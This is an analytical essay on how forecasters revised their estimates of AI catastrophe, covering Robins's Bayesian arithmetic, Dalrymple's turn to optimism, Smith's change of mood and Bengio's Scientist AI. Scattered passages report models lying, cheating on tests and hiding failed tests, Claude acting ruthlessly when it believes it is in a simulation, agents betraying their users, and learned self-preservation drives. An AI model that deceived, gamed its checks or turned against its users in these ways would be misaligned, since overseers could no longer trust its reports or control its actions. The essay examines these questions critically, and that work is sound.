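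Robins could have corrected directly for the superforecasters' underestimate of progress instead of giving them less weight. In the same survey, the median AI expert put the chance of a catastrophe by 2050 at 1% if progress was slow and 5% if it was rapid. If superforecasters had been assuming slow progress, and speed matters as much to their estimates, their 0.88% should become about 4.4%. With their weight still at 80%, Robins's own estimate would then have been 12%. To justify cutting their weight to 60%, he needed to believe that they also misjudge how dangerous a given level of AI would be.

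### New evidence and new method

Robins wrote that most of the increase came from changing his model, with new evidence adding a modest amount. His numbers allow a more exact answer:

| | Inside view 37.5% | Inside view 42.2% |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 method: multiply by 0.09 | 3.38% | 3.80% |
| 2026 method: 60% weight on 0.88% | 15.5% | 17.42% |

The estimate rose by 14.04 percentage points in total. Applying the evidence before the change in method moves the estimate from 3.38% to 3.80%, which is 3% of the rise. Applying it after the change moves the estimate from 15.5% to 17.42%, or 13% of the rise. The shares differ because the evidence adds 4.7 points to the inside view, and 9% of that gain carries through to the final estimate under the 2025 method, compared with 40% under the 2026 method.

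In log-odds, the evidence accounts for about 7% of the rise if it is counted before the change in method and about 8% if it is counted after. At low probabilities, log-odds measure proportional change, and the inside view grew by about an eighth. Multiplying the old and new inside views by 0.09 leaves that proportional growth unchanged. Under the 2026 method, the result grows by nearly the same proportion, because the superforecasters' figure is too small to reduce the growth much.

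The change of method had two parts, each of which would have roughly doubled the estimate. Dropping the factors for prophecies and insiders would have raised it from 3.38% to 7.5%, and replacing the factor of 0.2 with the 60% weight would have raised it from 7.5% to 15.5%.

"Method" and "evidence" partly overlap here, because events after June 2025 were part of the reason Robins came to trust superforecasters and insiders less. The 7% or 8% is the share due to new evidence about the eleven claims, and it excludes what he learned about the people he had been deferring to.

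If the 8% from the podcast was Robins's real view in July 2025, about half of the rise in log-odds happened during one conversation, within five weeks of the original post. The 2026 post doesn't mention the 8%, and he may not have kept to it, since he said on the podcast that his gut feeling was lower.

### Averaging answers to different questions

A weight of 60% sounds as though superforecasters dominate the result. In fact they contribute 0.53 of the 17.42 points, and Robins's inside view contributes the rest. When one number is far smaller than the other, an ordinary weighted average is little more than a fraction of the larger one. He acknowledged that his weight was "largely arbitrary" and that he could have averaged on a logarithmic scale. With the same weights, that choice changes the answer more than everything he learned about the eleven claims:

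| Estimate given 60% weight | Average of probabilities | Average of log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (superforecasters, by 2030) | 16.9% | 1.4% |
| 0.88% (superforecasters, by 2050) | 17.4% | 4.9% |
| 2% (AI experts, by 2050) | 18.1% | 7.9% |
| 2.4% (superforecasters, by 2100) | 18.3% | 8.7% |

The experts' figure is from Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). Averaging probabilities makes sense if Robins thinks there is a 60% chance that the superforecasters' view of AI is right and a 40% chance that his is. Averaging log-odds makes more sense if both are imperfect estimates based on the same evidence, because it gives full weight to the confidence behind a very low estimate. If he had averaged log-odds, his p(doom) would have risen from 3.38% to only 4.9%.

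The numbers he averaged also refer to different things. His inside view assumes AGI by 2040, while the superforecasters' 0.88% covers the period to 2050. Their figure is for a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the world's people die within five years because of AI. This is broader than extinction, but it excludes a permanent loss of control in which most people survive. His estimate of doom still includes the futures in which AI itself is no threat but peace fails. Removing them all would lower his inside view to 32.9% and his final estimate to 13.7%. That may overcorrect, since some of those futures include wars that would kill more than a tenth of humanity.

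Readers had pointed out a similar mismatch in 2025. Peter Wildeford, a forecaster who took part in the study behind the 0.12%, put his own p(doom) at 20–30% but literal extinction below 5%, and said that people routinely misread the result. Jeroen Willems checked the study and found that its definition also covered a collapse lasting a million years. Lukas Finnveden replied that the definition would still exclude a case where an AI seized all power but kept more than a million people alive. Willems also noted that the organisers had deliberately sought forecasters sceptical of AI risk, so their average was a poor guide to what superforecasters in general believe.

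Robins never believed his estimates were as precise as the two decimal places in 2.76% and 17.42% suggest. On the podcast he said that a 95% range for his p(doom) would be about one in a thousand to 80% or 90%. Because he published each step, Jason could find the 9% ceiling in a day, and Robins could later say exactly which steps he no longer accepted. But publishing the steps did not guarantee that anyone would find every fault. In the 2026 post, Robins rejects the Bayes factors because he had trusted the wrong people too much, and he never mentions that he had multiplied the wrong quantity.

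## David Dalrymple: from a high estimate to under 5%

Robins published nearly every step of his calculation. David Dalrymple lowered his estimate by more, but says he cannot share the evidence that convinced him most. Dalrymple, who writes online as davidad, led a £59 million research programme called Safeguarded AI at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency until the spring of 2026. Under the programme's approach, engineers would keep powerful AI in a secure container and take out only work that came with a mathematical proof of its correctness.

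Dalrymple's earliest figure comes from *Alignment with Awakening*, a mid-2026 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. The host, Nathan Labenz, had Anthropic's model Fable 5 write the introduction, which puts Dalrymple's p(doom) in the seventies in 2022. Two hours into the recording, Dalrymple confirms this, saying that he and the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch were both "in the 70s" at about that time, though he was recalling the number four years later and wasn't quite sure of the year.

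According to Transformer, Dalrymple lowered his risk estimate from 40–50% to 5–8% in January 2026, and he assumed no further progress on alignment for the new figure. He gave the 5–8% figure in a written conversation that month, which he and Vals published as *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism*, and called a risk of that size unacceptable. By the time he spoke to Labenz, his estimate was "less than 5%".

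| Period | Before | After | Factor required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 to the end of 2025 | 70–79% | 40–50% | 2.3 to 5.6 |
| January 2026 | 40–50% | 5–8% | 7.7 to 19 |
| January to mid-2026 | 5–8% | 5% | 1 to 1.7 |
| Whole change | 70–79% | 5% | 44 to 71 |

Rewording a question could explain the last step. The January fall is the largest, making up about three-fifths of the total change in log-odds, using the midpoint of each range. For a single observation to justify Dalrymple's total change, it would need to have had at most a 2.3% chance of appearing in a world heading for catastrophe.

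### Two changes of mind

Dalrymple read Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* in 1999, when he was eight, and for about 15 years he expected very intelligent machines to be very wise. In some of his first comments on LessWrong, around 2012, he wrote that he wasn't worried about AI risk because minds would be drawn naturally towards a good set of values. He later retracted those comments, but in January 2026 he said he was tempted to "unretract" them.

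He became pessimistic in between because of programs that played Go. He told Labenz that the turning point was AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games and still beat the version that had studied them. This suggested that a machine could become very good at strategy without learning anything about what people value. In the January conversation, though, he had named the original AlphaGo's victory over the champion Lee Sedol. He dates his pessimistic period from 2016, which fits Lee's match better, since DeepMind did not publish AlphaGo Zero until 2017. Either program could have prompted the worry, but the two accounts show how easily a careful person can misremember what changed their mind.

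He then spent some time in Oxford's philosophy faculty, trying to work out how anyone could train a machine to be wise. He got stuck and turned to containment. But whenever a new language model came out, he talked to it to see whether the models were becoming wise. He concluded that they weren't, from GPT-2 through OpenAI's o3, which he calls a pathological liar. In 2025 he thought Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Opus 4 were going in the right direction, and with Gemini he began making progress on the questions he had abandoned at Oxford. He thought Opus 4.7 and 4.8 were worse and Fable 5 was better again.

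He attributes the improvement to how developers train these models. He thinks people are fairly good on average, so a model that learns from their writing starts with a slight inclination towards good. Researchers have found that teaching a model to write insecure code can make it praise Hitler, which suggests that models represent good and evil as opposite ends of a single direction. Dalrymple infers that training any real virtue should pull the whole model towards the good end. Rewarding it only for passing tests pulls it towards the bad end, because it can pass by cheating, and he blames this for o3's lying. He expects companies to correct the balance between these two kinds of training, since customers don't want products that deceive them.

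The dates support this account. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Opus 4, the first models to encourage him, came out in the year before the January estimate. He had feared that AI would become capable of catastrophe while it was still in an awkward stage, clever but unwise. He now thinks models are leaving that stage and that catastrophic abilities are at least a year away. His account explains less well the earlier fall from the seventies to 40–50%, which he doesn't date. If models kept failing his tests until 2025, their wisdom can't have lowered his estimate before then.

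Some of the news was bad. Until 2025 his plan relied on governments agreeing that everyone with enough computing power would use AI safely. He now thinks such an agreement is out of reach, partly because China is trying to make its own advanced chipmaking equipment, and he expects some AI systems to go rogue. Going from 45% to 6.5% divides his odds of doom by about 12. If losing hope of an agreement should have multiplied those odds by 1.5, the good news in January had to justify dividing them by about 18.

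### A premise about morality

Dalrymple is a moral realist, meaning he thinks some moral claims are true regardless of anyone's opinion. He also thinks that reflection leads different minds to the same truths, much as mathematicians in ancient China and Babylon found the same quadratic equation. In *Dialogue*, he and Alfour debate whether there is a "natural abstraction" of Good, a concept that very different minds would all arrive at because it reflects reality. Dalrymple thinks there is, and that recent models have learned it but don't yet act on it reliably.

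Dalrymple compares values to a landscape with a wide basin. An AI that starts anywhere inside the basin will move towards the bottom as it reflects on its values or improves its own design, so it only has to start in roughly the right place. The basin makes the models' present behaviour far more reassuring, because without it a model that gives wise answers in 2026 might have almost any goal once it's far more intelligent.

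Suppose two people both start at 45% and see the same wise answers. One rejects the premise and thinks the answers had a 95% chance of appearing in a safe world and an 80% chance in a doomed one, a factor of 1.2, which lowers the estimate to 41%. The other accepts the premise and thinks a doomed world is mostly one where models never entered the basin, so the answers had an 8% chance of appearing there. That makes the factor about 12 and lowers the estimate to 6.4%, in the middle of Dalrymple's January range. Someone who is half convinced of the premise after seeing the answers should end up at 24%.

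The first of his two arguments for the premise draws on evolutionary game theory. Humans prospered because they could tell what others were thinking and feeling, which helped them cooperate, and the cultures that lasted were those whose norms made cooperation easier. But cooperation is most beneficial when the parties need each other, and a superintelligence might not need us.

The second, stranger part concerns minds in separate possible universes, which can't communicate but can reason about one another and simulate one another's worlds. Dalrymple thinks they would settle on common rules that benefit everyone, and that being good means living by the rules of the largest coalition that forms this way. A commenter under the conversation with Vals called this theory a "promissory note" and asked whether anyone could define the largest coalition robustly, and whether its rules would allow humans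 to flourish in the near term.

Dalrymple told Labenz that moral realism is also the heart of his disagreement with Eliezer Yudkowsky. As he describes it, Yudkowsky thinks a mind could reach any of millions of consistent sets of values by reflection, and ours is only one of them. On that view, people have no reason to expect that they'll like the values a machine reaches, even if it reflects deeply.

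The premise also depends on the models. Dalrymple's belief in a natural abstraction of Good had weakened after 2016, and he told Alfour that it returned over the past year "as a result of talking to LLMs about it". So the conversations lower his estimate by convincing him both that models are good and that goodness lasts. If the models misled him, both beliefs could be wrong.

### Passing the test by reflection

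Dalrymple told Alfour that what he had seen was "vastly more likely" under his old belief that intelligence brings morality than under his later belief that intelligence can exist without morality. The comparison omits a third possibility. Developers train language models on human writing and then on human approval, so a model might give wise-sounding answers because people like them. Fable 5's introduction to the podcast raises this problem. The model's agreement with Dalrymple is equally likely whether models have understood something real about goodness or just reproduce very accurately what wise-sounding people approve of.

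Dalrymple has considered the idea, since he told Alfour in his opening statement that models have grasped Good "rather than merely mirroring human values". He doesn't describe a test that would tell the two apart. Even a small chance of mirroring greatly weakens the evidence. In the next table, a model that mirrors has a 95% chance of passing his test whether the world is safe or doomed. A model that doesn't mirror has a 95% chance of passing if the world is safe and an 8% chance if it is doomed, as before.

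| Chance that models pass by mirroring | Factor | 45% falls to |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 11.9 | 6.4% |
| 10% | 5.7 | 13% |
| 30% | 2.8 | 23% |
| 50% | 1.8 | 31% |
| 100% | 1.0 | 45% |

Testing more models doesn't remove the problem, because if one model can pass by mirroring Dalrymple, others can too. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 would each need a factor of only about 2.3 to produce the January fall together, but that assumes they are three independent pieces of evidence, which they may not be if all three can pass in the same way.

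His method makes mirroring quite likely. He advises people to remove the provider's standing instructions, write new ones with the model, and stay friendly and curious for a dozen messages before raising their deepest philosophical questions. He recommends this because models often treat a stranger as a tester and give guarded answers. The approach may well bring out something that hostile questioning hides, but it also gives the model a dozen messages of information about what this person finds profound.

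Steerability could therefore produce the result that Dalrymple takes as evidence of wisdom. He told Labenz that a model's instructions strongly shape "the character of the mind that shows up". A model that can take on many characters can take on a wise one for a user who hopes to find it, and a different one for someone else. Alfour said that models give contradictory moral answers depending on the prompt, and that what people draw out of them is closely related to their own psychology.

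Still, Dalrymple's test can produce a negative answer. Every model failed it for years, and Opus 4.7 and 4.8 failed it even though a newer model would presumably be better at flattering him. This is some evidence that he's detecting a real difference between models. Cameron Berg, who studies whether AI systems have experiences, tried to measure one such difference. He asked each model whether there was anything it was like to be it, and then told it not to hedge. Opus 4.5 and 4.6 usually switched to yes, while 4.7 and 4.8 stayed uncertain. The result matches Dalrymple's ranking, but a company could train a model to be more cautious about this question without changing how dangerous it is.

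Dalrymple says that he and others with over 1,000 hours of experience can get a good sense of a new model in about two hours. This would be easy to check: several of them could rate unlabelled models separately, and someone else could compare their ratings with how often each model cheats or lies when it works unsupervised. If the ratings agreed with one another and predicted the cheating and lying, outsiders would have evidence they could use, though it wouldn't show whether good character survives a large increase in intelligence.

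### How much his conviction should count

Dalrymple calls his evidence "radically empirical". He compares it to having had an experience, and he thinks he was right to be convinced by it. But he told listeners they would be wrong to change their minds based on his conviction, because they haven't had the experience.

His conviction is still evidence, and its strength depends on how likely he was to become convinced whether or not he was right. Perhaps someone with his history would become convinced 90% of the time if models were wise and 60% of the time if they were mirrors. His conviction would then favour wisdom by a factor of 1.5. The 60% is high because he had believed something similar as a boy and as a young man, and people return to old beliefs more easily than they acquire new ones. On the other hand, he had spent years on containment, which matters most if AI is untrustworthy, and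 had been, in his own words, "the most formal verification of the formal verification guys". His change of mind is stronger evidence because it made much of that work less necessary.

Alfour, who runs projects that organise people to slow AI development, objected to the method. He argued that spending a long time with anything changes what people associate with what, what they find beautiful and whose opinion they care about, and that neither intelligence nor a stable personality protects them. He told Dalrymple that he and others had expected his confidence to come back in this way. Dalrymple replied that he had deliberately let the models influence him so that he could learn more from them. He conceded that he would have stayed away from them if he had cared only about his own "epistemic integrity".

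As a precaution, Dalrymple stopped talking to models for a week in late 2024 and again in the second quarter of 2025, and both times asked people whether he should go further. He still wants some people to avoid language models altogether, in case the models are distorting everyone else's judgement. He advises the rest to insist on honesty and learn to spot ever subtler deceptions. Alfour thought this advice harmful, because someone who stops finding deceptions may have reached the limit of what they can detect. Dalrymple answered that he still finds subtle ones every day. He attributes them to faulty training and thinks he can perceive a more truthful tendency underneath.

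Dalrymple says that pleasant experiences with language models helped to lower his estimate, whereas readers had to guess whether this was true of Bailey and Young. The reason he gives appears to be the real one, so his account of why he changed his mind is probably accurate. But that reason may still not justify lowering the estimate by a factor of 12.

Critch also started with an estimate between 70% and 80%, and Dalrymple says that Critch's views on cooperation between possible worlds are closer to his own than anyone else's. By Dalrymple's account, Critch has come down too, but only to somewhere below 50%. He worries mostly that humans will fail to coordinate. Going from 70% to just under 50% requires dividing the odds by only a little more than 2.3, so someone who shares much of Dalrymple's philosophy can remain well above 5%. Critch's lower estimate also isn't independent confirmation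 of Dalrymple's, because it came partly from their conversations. The same caution applies to other people Dalrymple has influenced, such as Richard Smith.

### One per cent for being wrong

When Labenz asked what was in the remaining 5%, Dalrymple listed five dangers and gave each of them about one percentage point:

- He is wrong that minds converge on wisdom.
- Solar farms for AI compete with agriculture for land, and humans lose.
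- Someone uses AI to make a biological weapon that kills everyone.
- A country attacks with an untested military AI, wrongly believing that it has the advantage.
- Two strong coalitions, right about many things but violent, go to war.

We can work out how sure he is from the first item, because the chance that he's wrong about wisdom, multiplied by the chance of catastrophe if he is, has to equal 1%. In 2022, when he had little faith in the idea, his p(doom) was in the seventies. If the risk without it were still 70%, the chance that he's wrong could be at most 1.4%. If the risk were 40%, the low end of his later estimate, it could be at most 2.5%. That is unusually high confidence for a theory that combines a disputed position in ethics with a prediction about machines nobody has built.

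He may instead think that AI would probably turn out well even if he is wrong about wisdom. If the risk without convergence is only 10%, he can allow a 10% chance of being wrong. But then most of the fall since 2022 must come from reasons unrelated to moral realism, such as slow progress or competition between companies, and he would need to show that those reasons could justify it.

The figures for the five items are rough. Dalrymple told Labenz that a better coordinated humanity should pause for about 12 years and develop enough alignment techniques to bring the risk down to around 2%. Better alignment would help with the first danger and perhaps with the war between coalitions, but removing both entirely would still leave 3%, which is above his 2% target.

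### Which futures count as doom

Dalrymple thinks it "100% inevitable" that biological humans will gradually lose their power to AI, and he expects them to have none in a hundred years. He doesn't think this is necessarily bad, because he believes people can flourish without being in charge. In January he went further and called it an "anti-goal" for recognisably human systems to keep control of the distant future. He hopes to have his own mind uploaded to a computer, and expects people to look at their AI successors and see themselves "fully realized".

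Many people would call that future a catastrophe. The Summit on Existential Security's survey, where the median answer was 25%, counted permanent human disempowerment along with extinction. If it had covered the next hundred years and Dalrymple had taken the words literally, he would have had to answer nearly 100%. Dan Hendrycks's *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) shows how sharp this disagreement has become. Hendrycks warns that utilitarians at AI companies imagine a cosmos full of blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to bring it about. Dalrymple rejects utilitarianism and counts extinction as doom, so the warning doesn't describe him. But a reader who thinks humans should stay in control would have to add a great deal to his 5%.

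He also leaves out a 20–30% chance of a "non-catastrophic but somewhat dystopian" future, in which too few people or organisations hold power. Including it would give a total of 25–35%. If his 2022 figure had covered such futures, the change since then would require a factor of 4 to 11 instead of at least 44.

Dalrymple told Labenz that he had expected humans to lose power for as long as he could remember, which suggests that he changed his opinion of the AIs that will replace them rather than his definition. In his pessimistic years he feared a successor like AlphaGo Zero, with no values beyond winning, but he now expects something closer to a saint. He used to see AI taking over from humanity as the disaster and now finds it acceptable, so much of the drop in his estimate may come from reclassifying those futures. That is reasonable if he's right about the AIs, but it means his estimate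 depends on his values as well as his forecasts.

### The objection from people who work on models

Public measurements support part of what Dalrymple says. Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) reports that more capable models are also better aligned on several measures, including how well they follow their developers' specifications, but that the improvement isn't keeping up with the higher stakes. This evidence concerns present models, and Dalrymple's critics mostly doubt how much we can infer from those about later ones.

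Jan Leike and Ryan Greenblatt both expect the hard part of alignment to begin when models are well beyond human ability. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, agrees. He told Transformer that the crucial problem will be overseeing systems smarter than humans, and that nobody has yet seen how current methods cope with it. Franzen (2026) reports in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* that in September 2026 Hubinger put the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. The odds at 10% are only 2.1 times those at 5%, and a change of wording can produce a difference about that large. But Hubinger's figure covers only extinction and only ten years, so he and Dalrymple would probably be further apart if their estimates covered the same outcomes and period. Hubinger helps build and test the Claude models that impressed Dalrymple, so it is hard to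 argue that he would agree with Dalrymple if he knew them better.

Dalrymple answers that greater intelligence should help, because a cleverer mind sees moral truths more clearly. His argument depends on that premise. He admits that a "sharp left turn", in which a model's abilities suddenly leap ahead and its good behaviour doesn't follow, would be "a completely different story", and he thinks a serious warning of one could still persuade people that optimists like him had been wrong. Readers can therefore treat such a warning as a reason to reverse his lower estimate, though he didn't say how far it would rise.

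Alfour objected that models already deceive him regularly when he uses them for programming, and he expects a society of a million copies of Claude to do the same. Dalrymple agreed that models deceive people. He compared a model to a calculus student who understands differentiation but still makes mistakes in an exam. He blamed the deception on training that rewards passing tests and on hostile instructions from the companies that deploy the models. He wouldn't trust models with critical systems unless they had to prove their work correct.

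The comparison with the student helps only if models' bad behavior is a mistake, as when a student who wants the right derivative writes down a wrong one. A model that hides a failed test may have achieved exactly what training taught it to pursue. One commenter under the dialogue worried that a model may know what good means and not care.

Alfour also said he would expect a real understanding of Good to produce solutions to some long-standing moral disputes or coordination problems, or reliable knowledge of how to bring up children, and he saw no sign of these. Dalrymple predicted that much of the confusion about classic moral dilemmas will have dissolved by 2032. This prediction is a more public test than his conversations, but a slow one, and people could disagree about the result.

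Labenz described a future agent that completes three months of work from a single request but has a one-in-a-thousand chance of betraying its user. In his other answer, Dalrymple suggested having 20 AIs work together, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance per day of turning against the task. If they fail independently, a majority will practically never turn on the same day. But if one betrayal in ten came from a shared flaw that affects all 20 at once, the whole group would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of turning each day, or 3.6% a year.

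Dalrymple's example of a shared fault is Claude's behaviour in simulations. He thinks Anthropic has taught Claude to behave ruthlessly whenever it believes it's in one, by telling it during training that breaking the rules of a test is helpful. He thinks giving the AIs different instructions would probably be enough to deal with the danger, but he would also use models from different companies. He wants between 5 and 31 centres of power in any such coalition, a range he remembers from an analysis he never wrote up.

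### Similar evidence without the metaphysics

Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who left AI safety work in December 2025, also names model behaviour as a reason for optimism. He told Transformer that training on human data now produces something that understands human values "fairly innately". But his main argument is that developers can survive repeated failures at alignment and learn from them, which doesn't require values to converge across all possible minds.

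That argument can justify a very large reduction by itself. If each of ten generations of AI has a 10% chance of serious misalignment, and every such failure is fatal, the total risk is 65%. If people notice and correct 95% of failures in time, the total risk is 4.9%. This lowers the odds by a factor of 36, nearly as much as Dalrymple's whole revision requires, even though the models are just as likely to be misaligned.

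However, people have to keep catching a high share of failures. If they catch 80%, the total risk is 18%. Alfour expects failures to become harder to notice as models get better at meeting human expectations. Leike, who also counts on improving safeguards step by step, says the hard cases haven't arrived yet. Readers can check Garriga-Alonso's reasons, such as the smoothness of progress so far. Progress can stay smooth at the doubled pace METR estimated for Anthropic, but developers would then have half as long to learn from each mistake before the next model arrives.

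*How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* gives much the same reason for a smaller change of outlook. Its author became less worried over about five years, "primarily because of properties of LLMs" and because of progress in aligning them, but guesses that the work is only 10–20% done and says it isn't on track to be finished before superintelligence arrives. The author would not be comfortable letting AGI align itself unsupervised, and wants the field to grow more than twice as fast. Dalrymple draws the opposite practical conclusion from similar evidence. He thinks handing alignment research over to AI is within reach this year, and in January he argued that letting models improve themselves faster had become safer than stopping where they were.

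## Optimism without a new number: Richard Smith and Yoshua Bengio

Dalrymple's change of mind encouraged Richard Smith, a professor at Simon Fraser University in Canada who was writing a book called *Artificial Intelligence and Human Extinction Risk*. *(Somewhat) More Optimistic* (Smith, 2026), published on 18 March, describes how his outlook improved over the winter. Smith did not give his own p(doom) from before or after the change, but he recorded when his mood changed and when he found his reasons, which makes the timing test unusually easy to apply.

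In December 2025 Smith was "depressed as hell", and each new piece of evidence seemed worse than the last. At his brother's sixtieth birthday party he ranted about the end of days to a couple he didn't know. As the book came together in the new year, he thought doom was inevitable. About a month before he wrote the post, he started to feel more hopeful, and it bothered him that "nothing specific" was behind the change. When a friend came over to talk about p(doom), Smith had a feeling but no facts or logic to support it. He found his reasons in the week he wrote the post.

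### A feeling in February, reasons in March

| Reason | When it became available | When Smith took it in |
|---|---|---|
| Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's argument that AI will spread slowly, as other technologies did | April 2025 | That week |
| Melanie Mitchell, Rodney Brooks and Gary Marcus's doubts about an intelligence explosion | Mostly 2025 or earlier | That week |
| Redwood Research's writing on how alignment might be possible | Mostly 2025 or earlier | Apparently that week |
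| Dalrymple's tweet | Probably January 2026 | Apparently that week |
| Other designs for AI from LeCun, Bengio, Stuart Russell and Hinton | From 2019 onwards | No date given |
| An AI that failed a number-guessing game, and a model he ran on his own computer | No date given | No date given |
| Reviews of legal liability and product standards for AI | No date given | No date given |

The reasons Smith found that week fail the timing test, because they cannot have caused a change that happened a month earlier. He admits that most of what he read was published in 2025 and that he should have known about it. He had seen other people cite Narayanan and Kapoor's essay but hadn't read it closely. Its main argument was already familiar to him, since he had spent years studying how innovations spread. The essay may have led him to apply that knowledge to AI. That would count as a new argument, but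 it would date from March.

The undated reasons could have come before the dated ones. The most interesting is his experience of running a model at home. Watching it reason before it answered made him more confident that he could control it, and made the awe people feel when they chat with such systems seem like projection. If this happened in February, his impression that the model could be steered may have started the change. But he lists it among "small things", and a model that fits on a professor's computer is weak evidence about a superintelligence.

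His post suggests two other possible causes. Before Christmas he had vowed to lighten up to avoid burdening his friends and family. His mood may also have lifted when he stopped spending his days on extinction, since the manuscript had "long gone" to the editor by mid-March.

Smith gives no estimate of his own, but *Treacherous Tech* includes one by Michael Tyshenko, a professional risk analyst, who calculated a 12.8% risk by 2070. Smith's post calls this the risk of extinction, but the title of Tyshenko's chapter, as listed by Leiss and Smith, refers to loss of control, which people might survive. Tyshenko was still giving 12.8% in June 2026, three months after Smith's post.

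A 12.8% risk leaves an 87% chance of avoiding doom, so it was never a reason to think doom inevitable. Smith's despair in December therefore needs explaining as much as his hope in March. His mood may have been returning to roughly what the evidence in his own book supported.

Tyshenko's method also gives a rough idea of how much Smith's reasons could lower the risk estimate. For each of six threats, Tyshenko multiplied the chance that it arises by the chance that every safeguard against it fails, and added the results. An intelligence explosion contributes only about 1.6 percentage points to the total. If the sceptics had ruled it out completely, and alignment techniques and international governance worked as well as his most favourable figures allow, the total would still be about 9%, with the odds reduced by a factor of 1.4. Slow adoption of AI isn't one of his safeguards, so it might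 lower the total further. Smith's reasons can therefore support becoming "somewhat" more optimistic, though most of them arrived too late to have caused the change.

The book's demands are weak evidence of whether Smith stayed optimistic. In spring 2026 Leiss and Smith were calling for bans on superintelligence, and the retitled book, due in spring 2027, calls the risks "clearly unacceptable" and demands an indefinite global pause. Its publicity says that no benefit could justify even the remotest chance of extinction. Someone who believes that would demand the same pause whether their risk estimate was 12.8%, 9% or 1%.

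### What experiments found about mood and reasons

Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky tested the effect of mood on risk estimates in *Affect, Generalization, and the Perception of Risk* (1983). They had people read a short newspaper-style report of one person's death and then estimate how many people die each year from various causes. People who read the sad story gave higher estimates than people who had not. A report of a fatal stabbing raised estimates for unrelated dangers, such as natural disasters, just as much as for murder, although Johnson and Tversky had expected it to raise estimates for murder the most. A happy story lowered estimates for all causes by a comparable amount.

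A report of one stabbing contains no information about floods, so mood is the most likely explanation. Smith had been reading about human extinction for months, which is much more bad news than one newspaper story. His estimates could have risen as his mood worsened and fallen as it improved, even if he had learned nothing about AI.

Later studies support a link between feeling and judged risk but complicate it. John Mayer and colleagues (1992) found a similar pattern in people's everyday moods, without giving them a story to read. Jennifer Lerner and Dacher Keltner (2001) found that fearful people judged risks pessimistically and angry people optimistically, although both emotions are unpleasant. Melissa Finucane and colleagues (2000) told people about either the risks or the benefits of a technology, and people's opinion of the other changed too, as if one overall feeling governed both.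 *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (2022) reports two large replications with three technologies. People again judged riskier technologies to be less beneficial, and the strength of this link could depend on a passing mood. But telling people that a technology had few benefits did not make them think it riskier, so that part of the effect did not replicate.

Smith noticed that his feeling came before his reasons. Many people don't notice this, according to Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one of their experiments, 52 shoppers chose the best of four pairs of stockings in a row. The pairs were identical, but from left to right, the shares choosing each were 12%, 17%, 31% and 40%. No shopper mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied its influence when asked.

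The stocking experiment is famous, but its evidence is fairly weak. With so few shoppers, a spread that uneven would appear by chance between one and two times in a hundred. Ben Newell and David Shanks (2014) also argued that people probably inspected the stockings from left to right and preferred the latest pair unless it seemed worse. If so, position mattered only because it set the order of comparison, and the shoppers had little reason to mention it.

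Another of Nisbett and Wilson's experiments is closer to Smith's case. People memorised pairs of words, some of which were meant to bring a particular answer to mind. Those who had learned "ocean–moon", for example, were more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. Such pairs raised the frequency of the intended answers from 10% to 20%. When asked why they had thought of Tide, people said it was the best-known brand or their mothers used it. Those explanations may have been true and would have made sense to an outsider, but they left out the word pairs.

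In experiments on choice blindness, researchers can be surer that a stated reason did not cause the choice. For *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which was more attractive. In three of 15 rounds, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. People noticed the switch immediately in about 13% of cases, and in no more than 26% even counting suspicions they voiced later. When people missed the switch, most explained a choice they had never made. Some praised earrings that the woman they had picked wasn't wearing.

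The effect extends to opinions. Thomas Strandberg and colleagues (2018) secretly reversed some of participants' answers to a political survey, and the participants corrected only about half of the changes. A week later their views had shifted towards the false answers, and the shift was considerably larger among those who had been asked to argue for them. The researchers found the same in a second experiment with 232 people. People who were more involved in politics were no better at catching the changes, though people with stronger analytical skills were. Andrés Rieznik and colleagues (2017), working independently in Argentina, found that opinions held with little confidence were easy to switch and firmly held ones very hard.

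By this evidence, writing down reasons can strengthen an opinion that the reasons didn't cause. Smith's optimism in February was only a feeling, and weakly held views like that are the easiest to change. Listing his reasons in March may have made it firmer, though we can't tell from these experiments whether it did. He was more candid than most of the participants. He wrote that he saw signs of hope, then added that "choose to find" might be a better description.

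A reason can be good even if someone finds it after reaching the conclusion. Mathematicians often believe a theorem before they can prove it, and nobody rejects the proof because the hunch came first. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that AI will spread slowly, Smith had grounds for a lower estimate from the day he understood their argument, regardless of what had happened in February.

Smith went looking for sceptics, and someone who searches for credible people with reassuring opinions about AI will find them whether or not AI is dangerous. If the chance of success is 98% in a safe world and 95% in a doomed one, finding them favours safety by a Bayes factor of only 1.03. The quality of their arguments can add to this, provided he judges them as strictly as he would judge alarming ones. But he had previously spent months gathering evidence for a book about extinction, so his earlier reading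 was probably lopsided too, and a week with the sceptics may have made his reading more balanced overall.

### Bengio's optimism and his alarm

One of the designs that gave Smith hope was Scientist AI, from Yoshua Bengio and his non-profit organisation, LawZero. Two months earlier, Bengio had told Fortune that his optimism had risen "by a big margin" over the past year because of his own research (Goldman, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yoshua Bengio says he's found a fix*). Three years before the interview, he had felt "desperate", with no idea how to fix the problem. Now he was very confident that people could build AI systems without hidden goals.

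Bengio thinks both stages of a language model's training, on human writing and then on human approval, can give it goals nobody chose, such as a drive for self-preservation copied from humans. A Scientist AI would instead learn to estimate the probability that a statement is true. Its developers would label most of its training text as claims somebody made, and a much smaller part, such as verified proofs and the outputs of computer programs, as fact. The model would then learn to explain why people say what they do. If it read many claims that the Earth is flat, it would learn about the people making them and still conclude that the Earth is round.

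Training would reward the model only for explaining past data, not for what happened after it gave an answer. Bengio compares it to a climate model, whose forecasts don't depend on what people do with them. Companies could first use it as a guardrail that estimates how likely another AI's proposed action is to cause harm and blocks the action if the risk is too high. He thinks engineers could later build a safe agent around it.

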